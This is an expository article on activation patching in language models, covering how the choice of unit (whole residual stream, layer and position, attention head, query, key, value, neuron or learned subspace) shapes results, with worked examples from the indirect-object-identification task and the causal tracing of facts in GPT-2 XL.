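# Choosing what to patch in a language model: layers, token positions, attention heads, neurons and subspaces

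## What a patch replaces

Activation patching is a method for finding out which parts of a neural network produce a given behaviour. A researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its internal values with values it computed on another input, and looks at how the output changes. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a trained model's behaviour in terms of its internal parts, use the method mostly on language models. It is also called interchange intervention, resample ablation and causal tracing. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises against "causal tracing" because the term also refers to a variant that adds random noise to the input.

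In every patching experiment, the researcher has to decide how much to replace. The copied values might be the model's entire state at one word, the output of one small component, or a single number. What the result means depends a good deal on this choice.

### One forward pass

A forward pass is one complete computation from text to prediction. The models discussed here are transformers, the design behind most current language models. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token. In GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 768 entries and also encodes the token's position in the text.

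Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the rest of the model's computation as a series of additions to these vectors. Each token position has one running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it, and later layers read the sum. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with two kinds of component.

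Attention heads, of which GPT-2 small has 12 per layer, move information between positions. At position $i$, a head computes a query from the residual stream there and compares it with a key from each position up to and including $i$. The better a key matches the query, the larger the weight $a_{ij}$ on position $j$. The head then adds up what it reads from those positions in proportion to the weights:

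$$\text{head}(i) = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, the matrix $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, and $W_O$ maps the result back to the width of the residual stream. The queries and keys determine which positions the head reads from, and the values determine what it moves. The sum stops at $i$, so information only travels from earlier tokens to later ones, and a patch at the word "store" cannot change anything at the words before it.

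The MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream by a matrix $W_{in}$, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix $W_{out}$:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{out}\, g(W_{in}\, x)$$

The outputs of $g$ are the neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. Ferrando and colleagues use the word only for these values. The 768 entries of the residual stream are also coordinates, but one could rotate that whole space and the weights to match, which would change the entries without changing the model's outputs. Such a rotation does not work inside the MLP layer because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so there is more reason to expect individual neurons to be meaningful.

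After the last layer, the model multiplies the residual stream at the final position by one more matrix and gets a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. (The model also rescales the residual stream before each component reads it, a step called layer normalisation. It complicates the algebra slightly but not the picture.)

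### The name task and its measure

Take a sentence that begins "When Mary and John went to the store," and goes on "John gave a bottle of milk to". GPT-2 small should continue it with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, call this task indirect object identification, or IOI. The indirect object (IO) is Mary, who receives the milk, and the subject (S) is John, who gives it. A model can solve the task by outputting whichever of the two names occurs only once. Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a set of attention heads.

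The usual measure of performance is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". A positive value means the model gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one. Over 100,000 such sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, and the difference was positive 99.3% of the time. A logit difference is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities, so a value of 3.56 makes "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John".

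The logit difference has two advantages over the probability of "Mary" as a metric. First, a component that raises the scores of all names would look as if it were solving the task if we measured probability, but its contribution cancels out of the logit difference. Second, components add to the residual stream, and a given addition changes the logits by about the same amount wherever they started. By contrast, Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to one logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the baseline.

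The logit difference also has weaknesses. A patch that merely damages the model tends to push the two logits towards each other, which can look like a specific effect, so it is worth checking each logit separately too. A positive logit difference also does not guarantee a correct answer, because a third word may have a higher logit than both names. On the test sentences in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023), GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one about 99% of the time, but gave it the highest logit of any word only about 91% of the time.

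### Three runs

Patching compares two prompts. One is the base prompt, say the sentence about Mary and John above. The other is the source prompt, which differs from it in some chosen respect. The experiment then consists of three forward passes:

1. In the source run, the model processes the source prompt, and the researcher stores the values at a chosen site. A site is a place in the computation, given by layer, token position and component.
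2. In the base run, the model processes the base prompt without interference. This supplies the logit difference to compare against.
3. In the patched base run, the model processes the base prompt again, but when the computation reaches the site, the stored values overwrite some or all of the values there. The part that they overwrite is the unit.

Papers use different names for these runs. Heimersheim and Nanda call the base run the "destination", and *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses "donor" and "target". In the latter paper, each patch overwrites one head's output at one position, while all other heads, positions and MLP layers run unmodified. Components after the patch still perform their normal computation, but some receive altered input. Their outputs change as a result, which is how the patch reaches the logits.

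The two prompts also have to line up token by token, or the patch would copy values into a position with a different role. Wang and colleagues therefore used only names, places and objects that are one token long.

A patch can only reveal parts of the model that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from a prompt about the Louvre reveals the parts that deal with the landmark, and patching from an Italian translation reveals those that deal with the language. Being able to choose which difference to test is the main advantage over ablation, the older practice of setting a component's output to zero, which removes everything the component contributes at once.

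The total effect is the change in the output measure when the whole input switches from base to source. Suppose that in the source prompt Mary, not John, gives the milk. The right answer is then "John", and the logit difference, still "Mary" minus "John", goes from about 3.5 to about −3.5. The total effect is about −7, and we can then measure how much of it a given patch reproduces.

A different source prompt swaps only the two names in the first clause: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a bottle of milk to". John is still the giver and "Mary" is still the right answer, so the total effect is small. Even so, the model may well have an internal signal for whether the repeated name came first or second in that clause. In an ordinary run, this signal matches the actual order of the names. A patch can create a mismatch by leaving the words of the base prompt in place but changing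 the signal to indicate that the repeated name came first. If later heads use the signal to avoid the repeated name, they will avoid the first name, which in the base prompt is Mary, and the model should answer "John".

When Wang and colleagues copied the outputs of four heads from name-swapped prompts, the mean logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, although swapping the names in the input leaves the right answer unchanged. The effect of a part can thus be much larger than the total effect, so the total effect is a poor reference for measuring patches between this pair of prompts. Makelov and colleagues instead divide the drop in logit difference by the base run's logit difference. On their scale, 0% means no change, and anything above 100% means that the patch made the model favour the wrong name.

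For many other tasks, one prompt elicits the behaviour and the other does not, so the choice of base matters. Copying a unit from the working run into the failing run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and copying in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda use a toy circuit to show that the two tests can give different results. If an output requires both A and B, restoring A alone has no effect, but breaking A alone destroys the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring A alone recovers the behaviour, but breaking A alone has no effect. A unit may therefore appear useless only because the researcher copied in the wrong direction.

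### One formula for every unit at a site

Let $h_b$ be the state at the site in the base run and $h_s$ the state at the same site in the source run, both vectors of $d$ numbers. Let $P$ be a matrix whose columns are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is perpendicular to the others. The patch replaces

$$h_b \quad\text{with}\quad h_b + PP^\top (h_s - h_b)$$

The formula takes the difference between the two states, keeps only the part that lies along the columns of $P$, and adds this part to the base state. The product $PP^\top$ is the projection onto the subspace that the columns span, so the result depends only on that subspace and not on which columns are chosen to span it. Makelov and colleagues give both this formula and an equivalent one, $(I - PP^\top)h_b + PP^\top h_s$, which may be easier to read. The source run supplies the part of the state inside the subspace, and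 the base run supplies the rest.

If $P$ is the identity matrix, the subspace is the whole space and the patched state is simply $h_s$. This is a whole-state patch. If $P$ has a single column with a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, the patch copies one coordinate, and at the hidden layer of an MLP this is a single-neuron patch. And if $P$ is a single column $v$ that a search procedure has learned, the formula becomes

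$$h_b + (v^\top h_s - v^\top h_b)\,v$$

which is a patch along a direction. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, take the same unified view and treat the patching of a neuron as subspace patching along that neuron's axis. Attention heads fit in as well. A head's output is a vector with a site of its own, and patching the head means patching the whole state at that site. A researcher therefore makes two choices, a site and a $P$, and talk of "bigger" or "smaller" units can refer to either.

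A state with two numbers is enough to show how the cases differ. Suppose the base state is $(4, 1)$ and the source state is $(2, 5)$, so the source minus the base is $(-2, 4)$.

| Unit | Columns of $P$ | Patched state |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ | $(2, 5)$ |
| First neuron | $(1,0)$ | $(2, 1)$ |
| Second neuron | $(0,1)$ | $(4, 5)$ |
| Diagonal direction | $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ | $(5, 2)$ |

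In the last row, the difference between the source and base states has a component of $(-2+4)/\sqrt{2} = \sqrt{2}$ along the diagonal. Multiplying the unit vector $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ by $\sqrt{2}$ gives $(1,1)$, and adding this to $(4,1)$ gives $(5,2)$. The patch has done what it should, because the sum of the two numbers is now 7, as in the source state, and the difference between them is still 3, as in the base state. But the first number is now 5, when it was 4 in the base run and 2 in the source run. A later component that reads only the first number therefore receives a value that neither run produced and that is further from the source value than the base value was.

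### The question of size

Patching the entire residual stream at the final position, after the last layer, reproduces the source run's output exactly, because the next-token logits depend on nothing else. This is true for any task and any mechanism, so the researcher learns nothing from it. Whole-state patches at earlier layers are more informative, but they have a milder form of the same problem because they replace whatever the model uses for the task along with much else that differs between the two prompts. A narrow change of prompt, such as swapping two names, reduces these extra differences but doesn't eliminate them.

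Smaller units avoid this problem but have others. One is that the model's variables may not line up with its neurons. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews evidence that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars, and that one feature may be spread over many neurons. If name order corresponds to a direction with equal weight on a hundred neurons, and the two runs differ only along it, patching any one of these neurons moves the state a hundredth of the distance between the runs along that direction. Someone who patched them one at a time and looked for a large effect would probably conclude, wrongly, that the layer plays no part in the task.

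Partial patches can also put the model into states that it does not reach on its own. Grant and colleagues give a geometric example. Suppose a two-number state always falls within a disc of radius $r$. Take a source state at the disc's rightmost point and a base state at its top, and copy the first number from the source to the base. The patched state lies at a distance of $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc, even though each number is within its normal range. If the later layers ignore the discrepancy, a claim about the model's output still holds. But the unfamiliar state may also make them behave in a way that they never would in normal operation.

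The worry is greater for learned directions, because the search selects a direction for its effect on the output. A direction might have that effect because it carries a signal that the model uses, or because the patch pushes the state somewhere unusual, from which the later layers happen to produce the answer the researcher was looking for. Makelov and colleagues argue that the second can happen, and that a patch can then appear to locate a variable that the patch itself created.

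## Patching the residual stream by layer and token position

Researchers who do not yet know how a model performs a task usually start with the residual stream, because every component reads from it and writes to it. They choose one token position and one layer, overwrite the whole residual stream vector there with the vector from the source run, and measure how much the output changes. They repeat this for every position and layer, then plot the effects as a heatmap with positions along one axis and layers along the other. The heatmap shows where the difference between the two prompts matters.

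The sentence about Mary, John and the bottle of milk has 16 tokens, so a full map of it in GPT-2 small takes 16 × 12 = 192 patched runs. Researchers generally average such a map over many pairs of prompts and often express each effect as a percentage of the total effect. Layer numbers here start at 0, and "layer 6" in a map means the residual stream after layer 6 has added its output.

### Reading the map on the name task

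The source prompt is the version in which Mary gives the milk. The two prompts differ only in the tenth token, the second mention of the subject (S2). We can fill in much of the map without running the model. The nine tokens before S2 are the same in both prompts and cannot attend to S2, so patching them has no effect at any layer. At the input to layer 0, the two runs differ only at S2, so patching it there produces 100% of the total effect. After layer 11, the prediction depends only on the last token, so patching that token gives 100% and patching any other gives 0%. The effect must pass from S2 to the last token between these two points, and the map is meant to show at which layers.

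Among the heads that Wang and colleagues identified, some in early layers detect at S2 that the name has already occurred. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe one in layer 0 that attends from S2 to the first mention and signals the repetition. Four other heads, in layers 7 and 8, then carry this information from S2 to the last token, where heads in layers 9 and 10 use it to copy the right name. The map for this pair should therefore show a strong effect at S2 up to about layer 6 and at the last token from about layer 8 onward.

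The map depends on the source prompt. Suppose the source prompt replaces "Mary" with "Anna", and we measure how far the output moves from "Mary" to "Anna". The effect should stay at the position of that name until layers 9 and 10, whose heads copy the name directly to the last token. Zhang and Nanda saw a similar dependence when they patched attention heads one at a time. When their prompts differed at S2, they missed most of the heads that copy the name, but when they changed the two names in the first clause, almost every variant of the method found all three of these heads. They recommend trying several choices of tokens to change.

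The map shows where the model carries information, which may not be where it computes it. The residual stream at layer 6 is the sum of the embedding and everything that layers 0 to 6 wrote at that position. If a head in layer 0 writes the relevant signal and nothing erases it, patching S2 at any layer from 0 to 6 will have a large effect, even if layers 1 to 6 did nothing for the task. A small effect doesn't show that the signal is absent. After layer 8, the vector at S2 may still contain the signal, but patching it does little because no later component reads the signal from there.

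Changes between neighbouring cells are more informative. If the effect falls at S2 and rises at the last token between two layers, attention must have moved the information, since MLP layers work on each position separately. The map does not show which head moved it.

Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, patched layer by layer to find where information about an earlier token reaches a later one. They fed Llama 2-7B words split into two pieces, such as "poor" as "po" and "or", and "error" as "err" and "or". They judged how well the model rebuilt each word by how closely the state at the last piece, late in the model, resembled the state for the intact word. The model rebuilt "poor" well and "error" badly. They then copied activations at the shared piece "or" from successful runs into failed ones. Patching before layer 1 had no effect because the state at "or" did not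 yet contain information about the first piece. Patching only the attention output in layer 1 closed 53% of the gap to the successful run.

### A complete layer and a single position

If we patch every position of one layer at once, the output changes by exactly the total effect, for any layer and task. The later layers compute the prediction from these vectors and nothing else that differs between the runs, so once all the vectors come from the source run, the rest of the computation matches the source run. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) state this as a theorem in *Whose Effect Is It?*, which holds when each layer depends only on the previous layer's states and the two prompts have the same length, the same padding and matching positions.

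Patching a complete layer therefore cannot locate anything. It is a convenient check on the code, because any result other than 100% means that one of these conditions fails or that the patch went into the wrong place.

Patching a single position can produce less than the total effect, because later layers still use the base run's activations at the other positions. Tanyel and Ayvaz illustrate this with Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and the movie review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it. Conclusion: This movie is". The source prompt changes the adjective and the verb to make the review negative, and they measure the logit of "terrible" minus the logit of "great". At layer 2, patching either word alone changes this difference about half as much as patching the whole layer. At layer 10, patching the verb produces only 9% of the total effect, because the model has by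 then moved much of the sentiment information towards the last word.

It would be natural to expect the effects within one layer to add up to 100%, and for small changes they do. Write $h_{b,t}$ and $h_{s,t}$ for the base and source states at position $t$, and $w_t$ for the gradient of the output measure with respect to the state there. Then, to first order,

$$T \approx \sum_t w_t^\top (h_{s,t} - h_{b,t})$$

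where $T$ is the total effect and each term approximates the effect of patching one position alone. Some of the terms can be negative. If so, the positive ones sum to more than $T$, and someone who patches only those positions will overshoot.

This seems to happen in Pythia-410m, a 24-layer model from EleutherAI. On sentiment prompts of the same kind, Tanyel and Ayvaz patched the adjective and the verb together and got 120.3% of the total effect at layer 14 and 121.7% at layer 15. The 95% intervals stayed above 104%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The patched run, which mixed states from both prompts, moved the output further than the source prompt itself did. If the first-order picture holds there, the remaining positions pull the output back by about 20% of the total effect. None of the other six models exceeded 100%, so the case is unusual, but it shows that the total effect isn't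 an upper limit for a partial patch. The fair baseline for patching a smaller unit, such as a learned direction, is the whole-state patch at the same positions.

For larger changes, the separate effects can add up to more or less than the combined effect. If patching either of two positions is enough to switch the answer, their separate effects sum to 200%. If both must be patched to switch it, each has zero effect alone, so a map built from single-cell patches will miss them.

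### Causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known maps of this kind in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, to find where a language model stores facts. They used GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 48 layers and 1.5 billion parameters, and 1,000 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which continues with "Seattle".

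They used noise instead of a second prompt. In the base run, they added random numbers to the embeddings of the subject, here "The Space Needle". These numbers had a standard deviation three times that of the token embeddings. The source run used the same prompt without noise. They then copied one residual stream vector at a time from the source run into the base run and measured how much of the right answer's probability this restored. They repeated this with ten samples of noise for each prompt.

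The noise cut the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.5%, a total effect that Meng and colleagues report as 18.6 percentage points. The map showed strong effects at the last token of the prompt in the final layers and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers. The first is unsurprising, since the model computes its prediction from that position. Restoring the single vector at the last subject token at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of the total effect.

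So by the middle layers, the vector at the last subject token contains much of the information the model needs for the answer. A residual stream map doesn't identify which components put that information there, so Meng and colleagues patched the outputs of MLP layers and attention layers separately. Restoring a single output of either kind generally had a negligible effect. They took this to mean that the information builds up over several layers, so they restored ten consecutive outputs at a time, from four layers below a given layer to five above it.

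With these windows, restoring the MLP outputs at the last subject token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring the attention outputs there recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, and its effect peaked for the window around layer 32.

To further test the role of the MLPs, Meng and colleagues restored a vector at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token to their values from the noisy run. Restoring a vector in the lowest layers then lost its effect, while restoring one in a higher layer kept most of its effect. Holding the attention outputs in the same way did not produce this difference between layers. This suggests that restoring a low-layer vector helps only because the middle-layer MLPs then process it.

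Meng and colleagues concluded that MLPs in the middle layers retrieve stored properties of a subject when the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any one of these middle layers could hold any given fact, and used this account to choose where to edit facts in the model's weights.

Their own examples include exceptions. For a prompt about who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player". For Madame de Montesson's place of death, the model seemed to rely mostly on the title "Madame". An average over 1,000 prompts at the last subject token hides such cases. The layer at which information reaches the last token also varies. *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes causal traces in which the average layer differs between prompts that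 call for a fact and prompts that call only for the end of a common phrase.

### What a window of layers adds

The evidence about MLPs depends on the ten-layer windows. If the layers in a window acted independently, patching them together should give about the sum of their separate effects. Zhang and Nanda compared the joint effect with this sum in GPT-2 XL, patching MLP outputs at the last subject token with the same kind of noise and the same probability measure.

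| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint patch divided by peak of the summed single-layer patches |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Patching one layer at a time gave only a weak peak, at layer 15, which the windows amplified. Zhang and Nanda propose two reasons. A joint patch may keep noisy information from flowing between the layers inside the window, which single patches don't do. The layers may also carry out one computation together, such as a large boost to the right answer, with no single layer contributing enough on its own. The ratios can't show whether the amplification is a by-product of the method, as in the first explanation, or reflects how the model works, as in the second. In either case, a peak plotted at layer 17 comes from patching a ten-layer band, so it is little evidence about layer 17 itself. Zhang and Nanda advise patching single layers first and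 using windows only when the single effects are small.

The noise affects the results as much as the windows do. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of ordinary prompts that differ in the subject, such as the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and repeated the MLP experiment on them with windows of five layers. The clear peak around layer 16 almost disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with these pairs.

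Zhang and Nanda do not call the noise results illusory, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, ordinary prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did. But they suspect that noise puts the model into states that training did not prepare it for. On the name task, the heads that copy the name normally put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the right name. When Zhang and Nanda added noise to S2, these heads put 0.26 on the right name and 0.21 on the wrong one.

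Even the finding about the last subject token depends partly on the measure. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers and compared the last subject token with the tokens in the middle of the subject. With ordinary prompts, the last token had 4.33 times the effect of the middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Under noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured by logit difference. The probability map may look so concentrated because probability is sensitive to the baseline.

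### Facts that pass through scattered layers

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, asked which layers have to process the tokens of an entity before the model can state a fact about it. They studied Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers), using 2,000 prompts per model that the model answered correctly, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

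Their method has two steps. The first finds the layer after which the entity needs no more processing. They take the state at "Angela Merkel" after some layer, copy it into all later layers at the same tokens, and check whether the model still answers "German". On average, the earliest layer that passed this test was 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen.

In the second step, Hochman and colleagues look for layers below this point that the model can do without. They feed the embedding of "Angela Merkel" directly into a higher layer and fill the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were not needed. They skip as many layers as possible, repeat the search from the layer they reach, and end with a short list of layers that suffice, which they call a path.

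The average path had 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the embedding as one step, so no single layer retrieved the fact. In 33.1% of cases in Llama and 78.6% in Qwen, the path skipped at least one intermediate layer. When the researchers let the search continue into later layers, they found a second path for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. The second paths were longer and ended much deeper, at layer 13.9 on average in Llama and 18.1 in Qwen.

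They also tested whether the finished state at the end of a path was enough. They put it into all later layers and replaced the entity's states in all earlier layers with those for the other person. Llama then failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.1%, so for many facts, later tokens must have read something from the entity before its representation was complete. A map that patches one cell at a time cannot show this dependence on several layers.

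These results fit part of the earlier account. The model processes the entity in the early to middle layers, and Meng and colleagues had already proposed that information accumulates over several MLPs. But we can no longer infer from a peak in the map that the fact is stored there. By the peak layer, the state contains enough information for the answer, but the layers that contributed it may be far apart. A weak effect is also poor evidence that a layer plays no part, since other layers may be able to compensate for it. The comparison is indirect, though, because Hochman and colleagues used larger and newer models and patched whole layers, so their paths do not separate MLPs from attention.

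Hochman and colleagues say it is unclear whether the model ever uses the alternative paths in an ordinary run, and a path that only works under heavy patching may be a leftover of training. The depth of the paths depends on the method. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with the latest state from the path instead of the states for the other person, the alternative paths in Llama ended at layer 17.7 instead of 13.9, although their length barely changed. The search also tries only a small share of the possible combinations, so it probably misses many paths that work.

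### Lining up positions across prompts

The base and source prompts have to line up token by token, so Hochman and colleagues pair each entity with another that has the same type, number of tokens and position in the sentence.

When researchers average patching results over many prompts, each cell should represent the same thing in every prompt. The simplest solution is to generate all prompts from one template. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) calls this full alignment and contrasts it with the partial alignment that Wang and colleagues used on the name task. Wang and colleagues' templates differ in wording and length but share five one-token roles: the indirect object, the first mention of the subject, the token after it, the second mention, and the last token of the prompt. Researchers can therefore average results by role even when a role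 falls at different positions in different prompts.

When a word spans several tokens, the experimenter must also choose which one to patch. The usual choice is the last token, and Busigin and Pinter give some support for it. In twelve models, they found that the pieces of a word come together at its last token within the first 6% to 30% of the layers. In earlier layers, the last token represents only its own fragment, so patching it copies only that piece of the word. The information that matters can also stay at the first token, as it does with "Windows Media Player".

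Some researchers avoid choosing token positions by adding up a component's effects over all of them. Haklay and colleagues studied edges, which are connections from the output of one component to the input of another. They used gradients to estimate the effect of patching each edge, which takes much less computation than running every patch. They show that summing over positions distorts these scores in two ways. An edge with an effect of +6 at one token and −5 at another gets a total of 1 and looks unimportant. An edge with an effect of 1 at each of ten tokens gets a total of 10 and outranks an edge with an effect of 8 at the one token where the model's answer is determined.

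They measured both distortions on the name task in GPT-2 small by comparing rankings of the edges. For the first, they compared a ranking that let positive and negative scores cancel across positions with one that did not, and 17.1% of the edges in the top 1% differed. As a control, they used one ranking method on different subsets of the data, and only 3.9% differed. For the second distortion, they compared a ranking by the sum over positions with one by the largest effect at any position. Here 17.5% of the top edges differed, against 3.6% for the same kind of control.

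Their alternative scores each edge separately at each position. To combine prompts of different lengths, they use a schema that divides every prompt into spans with named roles. For example, the subject is "war" in "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" and the two words "Black Plague" in another prompt. They sum the scores within each span and average them across prompts. On a task that asks for a later year than the one in the prompt, their method reproduced GPT-2 small's behaviour as well as the position-blind method did, with orders of magnitude fewer edges.

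The result depends on how one draws the spans. Haklay and colleagues had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, propose schemas, and on the year task it put all four digits of the starting year into one span. Small sets of edges found with this schema reproduced the behaviour less well than those found with a human-written schema that separated the first two digits from the last two. When they told Claude which tokens most affected the studied model's output, it made the same split as the human schema. A good division for one model may not suit another. On the name task in Llama-3-8B, the automatic schemas did slightly better than the roles people had worked out for GPT-2 small. The method also requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt, so a researcher cannot combine "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "Angela Merkel's mother tongue is" in one analysis.

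## Patching attention heads and their queries, keys, values and patterns

To find out which component moved information from one token to another, researchers patch the separate outputs that a layer adds to the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, a layer changes the vector $x$ at one position to

$$x + \text{head}_0 + \text{head}_1 + \dots + \text{head}_{11} + \text{MLP}$$

so there are thirteen terms to patch, twelve from attention heads and one from the MLP layer. The MLP layer reads the stream after the heads have written to it, so patching a head can also change the MLP term of the same layer.

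A sensible first step is to patch the summed output of a layer's heads separately from its MLP output. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) did this to study how models pick the letter in a multiple-choice question. The two prompts contained the same question with the right answer listed under different letters. In Olmo 7B Instruct, which has 32 layers, whole-state patches at the last token suggested that layer 24 was decisive. Patching the attention and MLP outputs separately then showed that the attention layers were mainly responsible for the choice in this model and two others.

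### Patching one head

A head computes its output in two steps. It first takes a weighted sum of value vectors, which in GPT-2 small gives a vector $z$ of 64 numbers, and then multiplies $z$ by its output matrix $W_O$ to get the 768 numbers that it adds to the residual stream. Most code does the second step for all the heads in a layer at once, by joining their twelve $z$ vectors end to end and multiplying the result by one large matrix. This produces only the sum of the heads' outputs, so researchers overwrite a head's 64 numbers before the multiplication. Since $W_O$ is the same in both runs, this has the same effect as replacing that head's term in the sum.

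GPT-2 small has 144 heads, so testing them individually takes 144 patched runs per pair of prompts. As with other units, the result depends on how the prompts differ. In *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023) used the prompt "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number up to 100. GPT-2 small continues it with another number 88.1% of the time. When they gave head 5.6 (layer 5, head 6, both counted from 0) a noisy version of the input, the rate fell to 82.5%. When they patched the head from a prompt with a different number, the rate was 88.0%. They suspect that the head helps register that the token is a number, regardless of which one. Patching between two prompts that both contain a number can't reveal this.

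### Inside the head

Replacing $z$ replaces everything the head does at that position. To see which part of its work matters, we need the full computation. At position $i$, the head computes

$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{64})}, \qquad z_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j$$

The weights $a_{ij}$ are the attention pattern. They are positive and sum to 1 for each reading position $i$. One can patch any of the four quantities:

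| Patch | What comes from the source run | What an effect indicates |
|---|---|---|
| Query | $q_i$ | The reading position now favours different keys |
| Key | $k_j$ | Position $j$ now attracts more or less attention |
| Pattern | $a_{ij}$ for all $j$ | It matters where the head reads |
| Value | $v_j$ | It matters what the head moves from position $j$ |

It is best to patch all the attention weights for one reading position together, because replacing only one would mean they no longer sum to 1.

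A toy version of a head that copies names shows how the results can differ. Suppose that at the last token of the sentence about Mary and John, the head puts a weight of 0.75 on the first name and 0.25 on the second, and ignores everything else. Reading "Mary" in full would add 4 to the logit difference, and reading "John" in full would subtract 4. The head's contribution is then $0.75 \times 4 - 0.25 \times 4 = 2$. Now take three different source prompts:

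| Source prompt | Weights | Values | Patch the pattern | Patch the values | Patch the whole output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary gives the milk | 0.25, 0.75 | +4, −4 | −2 | +2 | −2 |
| "Anna" replaces "Mary" | 0.75, 0.25 | 0, −4 | +2 | −1 | −1 |
| The first two names swap places | 0.25, 0.75 | −4, +4 | −2 | −2 | +2 |

With the first source prompt, only the pattern patch has an effect, because the head reads from a different position but the names are in the same places. With "Anna", only the value patch has an effect, because the head reads from the same position but the name there is different. When the two names swap places, both the pattern and the values differ between the runs, but patching the whole output changes nothing because the head copies "Mary" in both, from different positions. Someone who patched only whole head outputs with this pair of prompts would miss the head.

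A pattern patch doesn't show whether the query or the keys caused the pattern to change. Patching the query alone combines it with the base run's keys, and the resulting pattern may match neither run. For example, if a query and a key both change sign between the runs, their dot product is the same in both, but patching only one of them flips its sign.

### Tracing the name task backwards

Wang and colleagues found the circuit for the name task by starting at the logits and working backwards. They wanted to know which heads write the answer directly, and then which earlier heads influence those. An ordinary head patch can't separate these, because changing an early head also changes every later head that reads its output. So they introduced path patching, which patches the connection from one head, the sender, to one receiver:

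1. Run the model on the base and source prompts and store the outputs of all heads.
2. Run the base prompt again with the sender's output from the source run. Hold all other heads at their base outputs, let the MLP layers run normally, and record what arrives at the receiver, such as the query of a later head.
3. Run the base prompt once more, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it run normally.

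If the receiver is the final residual stream, the procedure measures the sender's direct effect on the logits. This direct effect includes paths through MLP layers but not through other heads.

Their source prompts replaced the names with three unrelated ones, such as Anna, Tom and Lucy, so that no name occurred twice. They patched the connections from each head at the last token to the logits. Patching heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 sharply lowered the logit difference. Patching 10.7 and 11.10 raised it, so those two heads normally reduce the model's preference for the right answer.

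The three helpful heads attend mostly to the right name. To test whether they copy whatever name they attend to, Wang and colleagues took the residual stream at a name after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by a head's value and output matrices, and converted the result to logits. For these three heads, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Wang and colleagues therefore called the three heads name movers.

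The name movers' query at the last token must explain why they attend to the right name. Their values only determine what they copy, and the keys at the first two names can't depend on which name is repeated, because both names come before the repetition. Wang and colleagues patched the connection from each earlier head to the name movers' queries, and found that patching the connections from heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 lowered the logit difference. When they patched all four connections at once, the name movers' attention moved from the right name to the first mention of the repeated one. The four heads therefore normally steer the name movers away from the repeated name, which is the subject (S), so Wang and colleagues call them S-inhibition heads.

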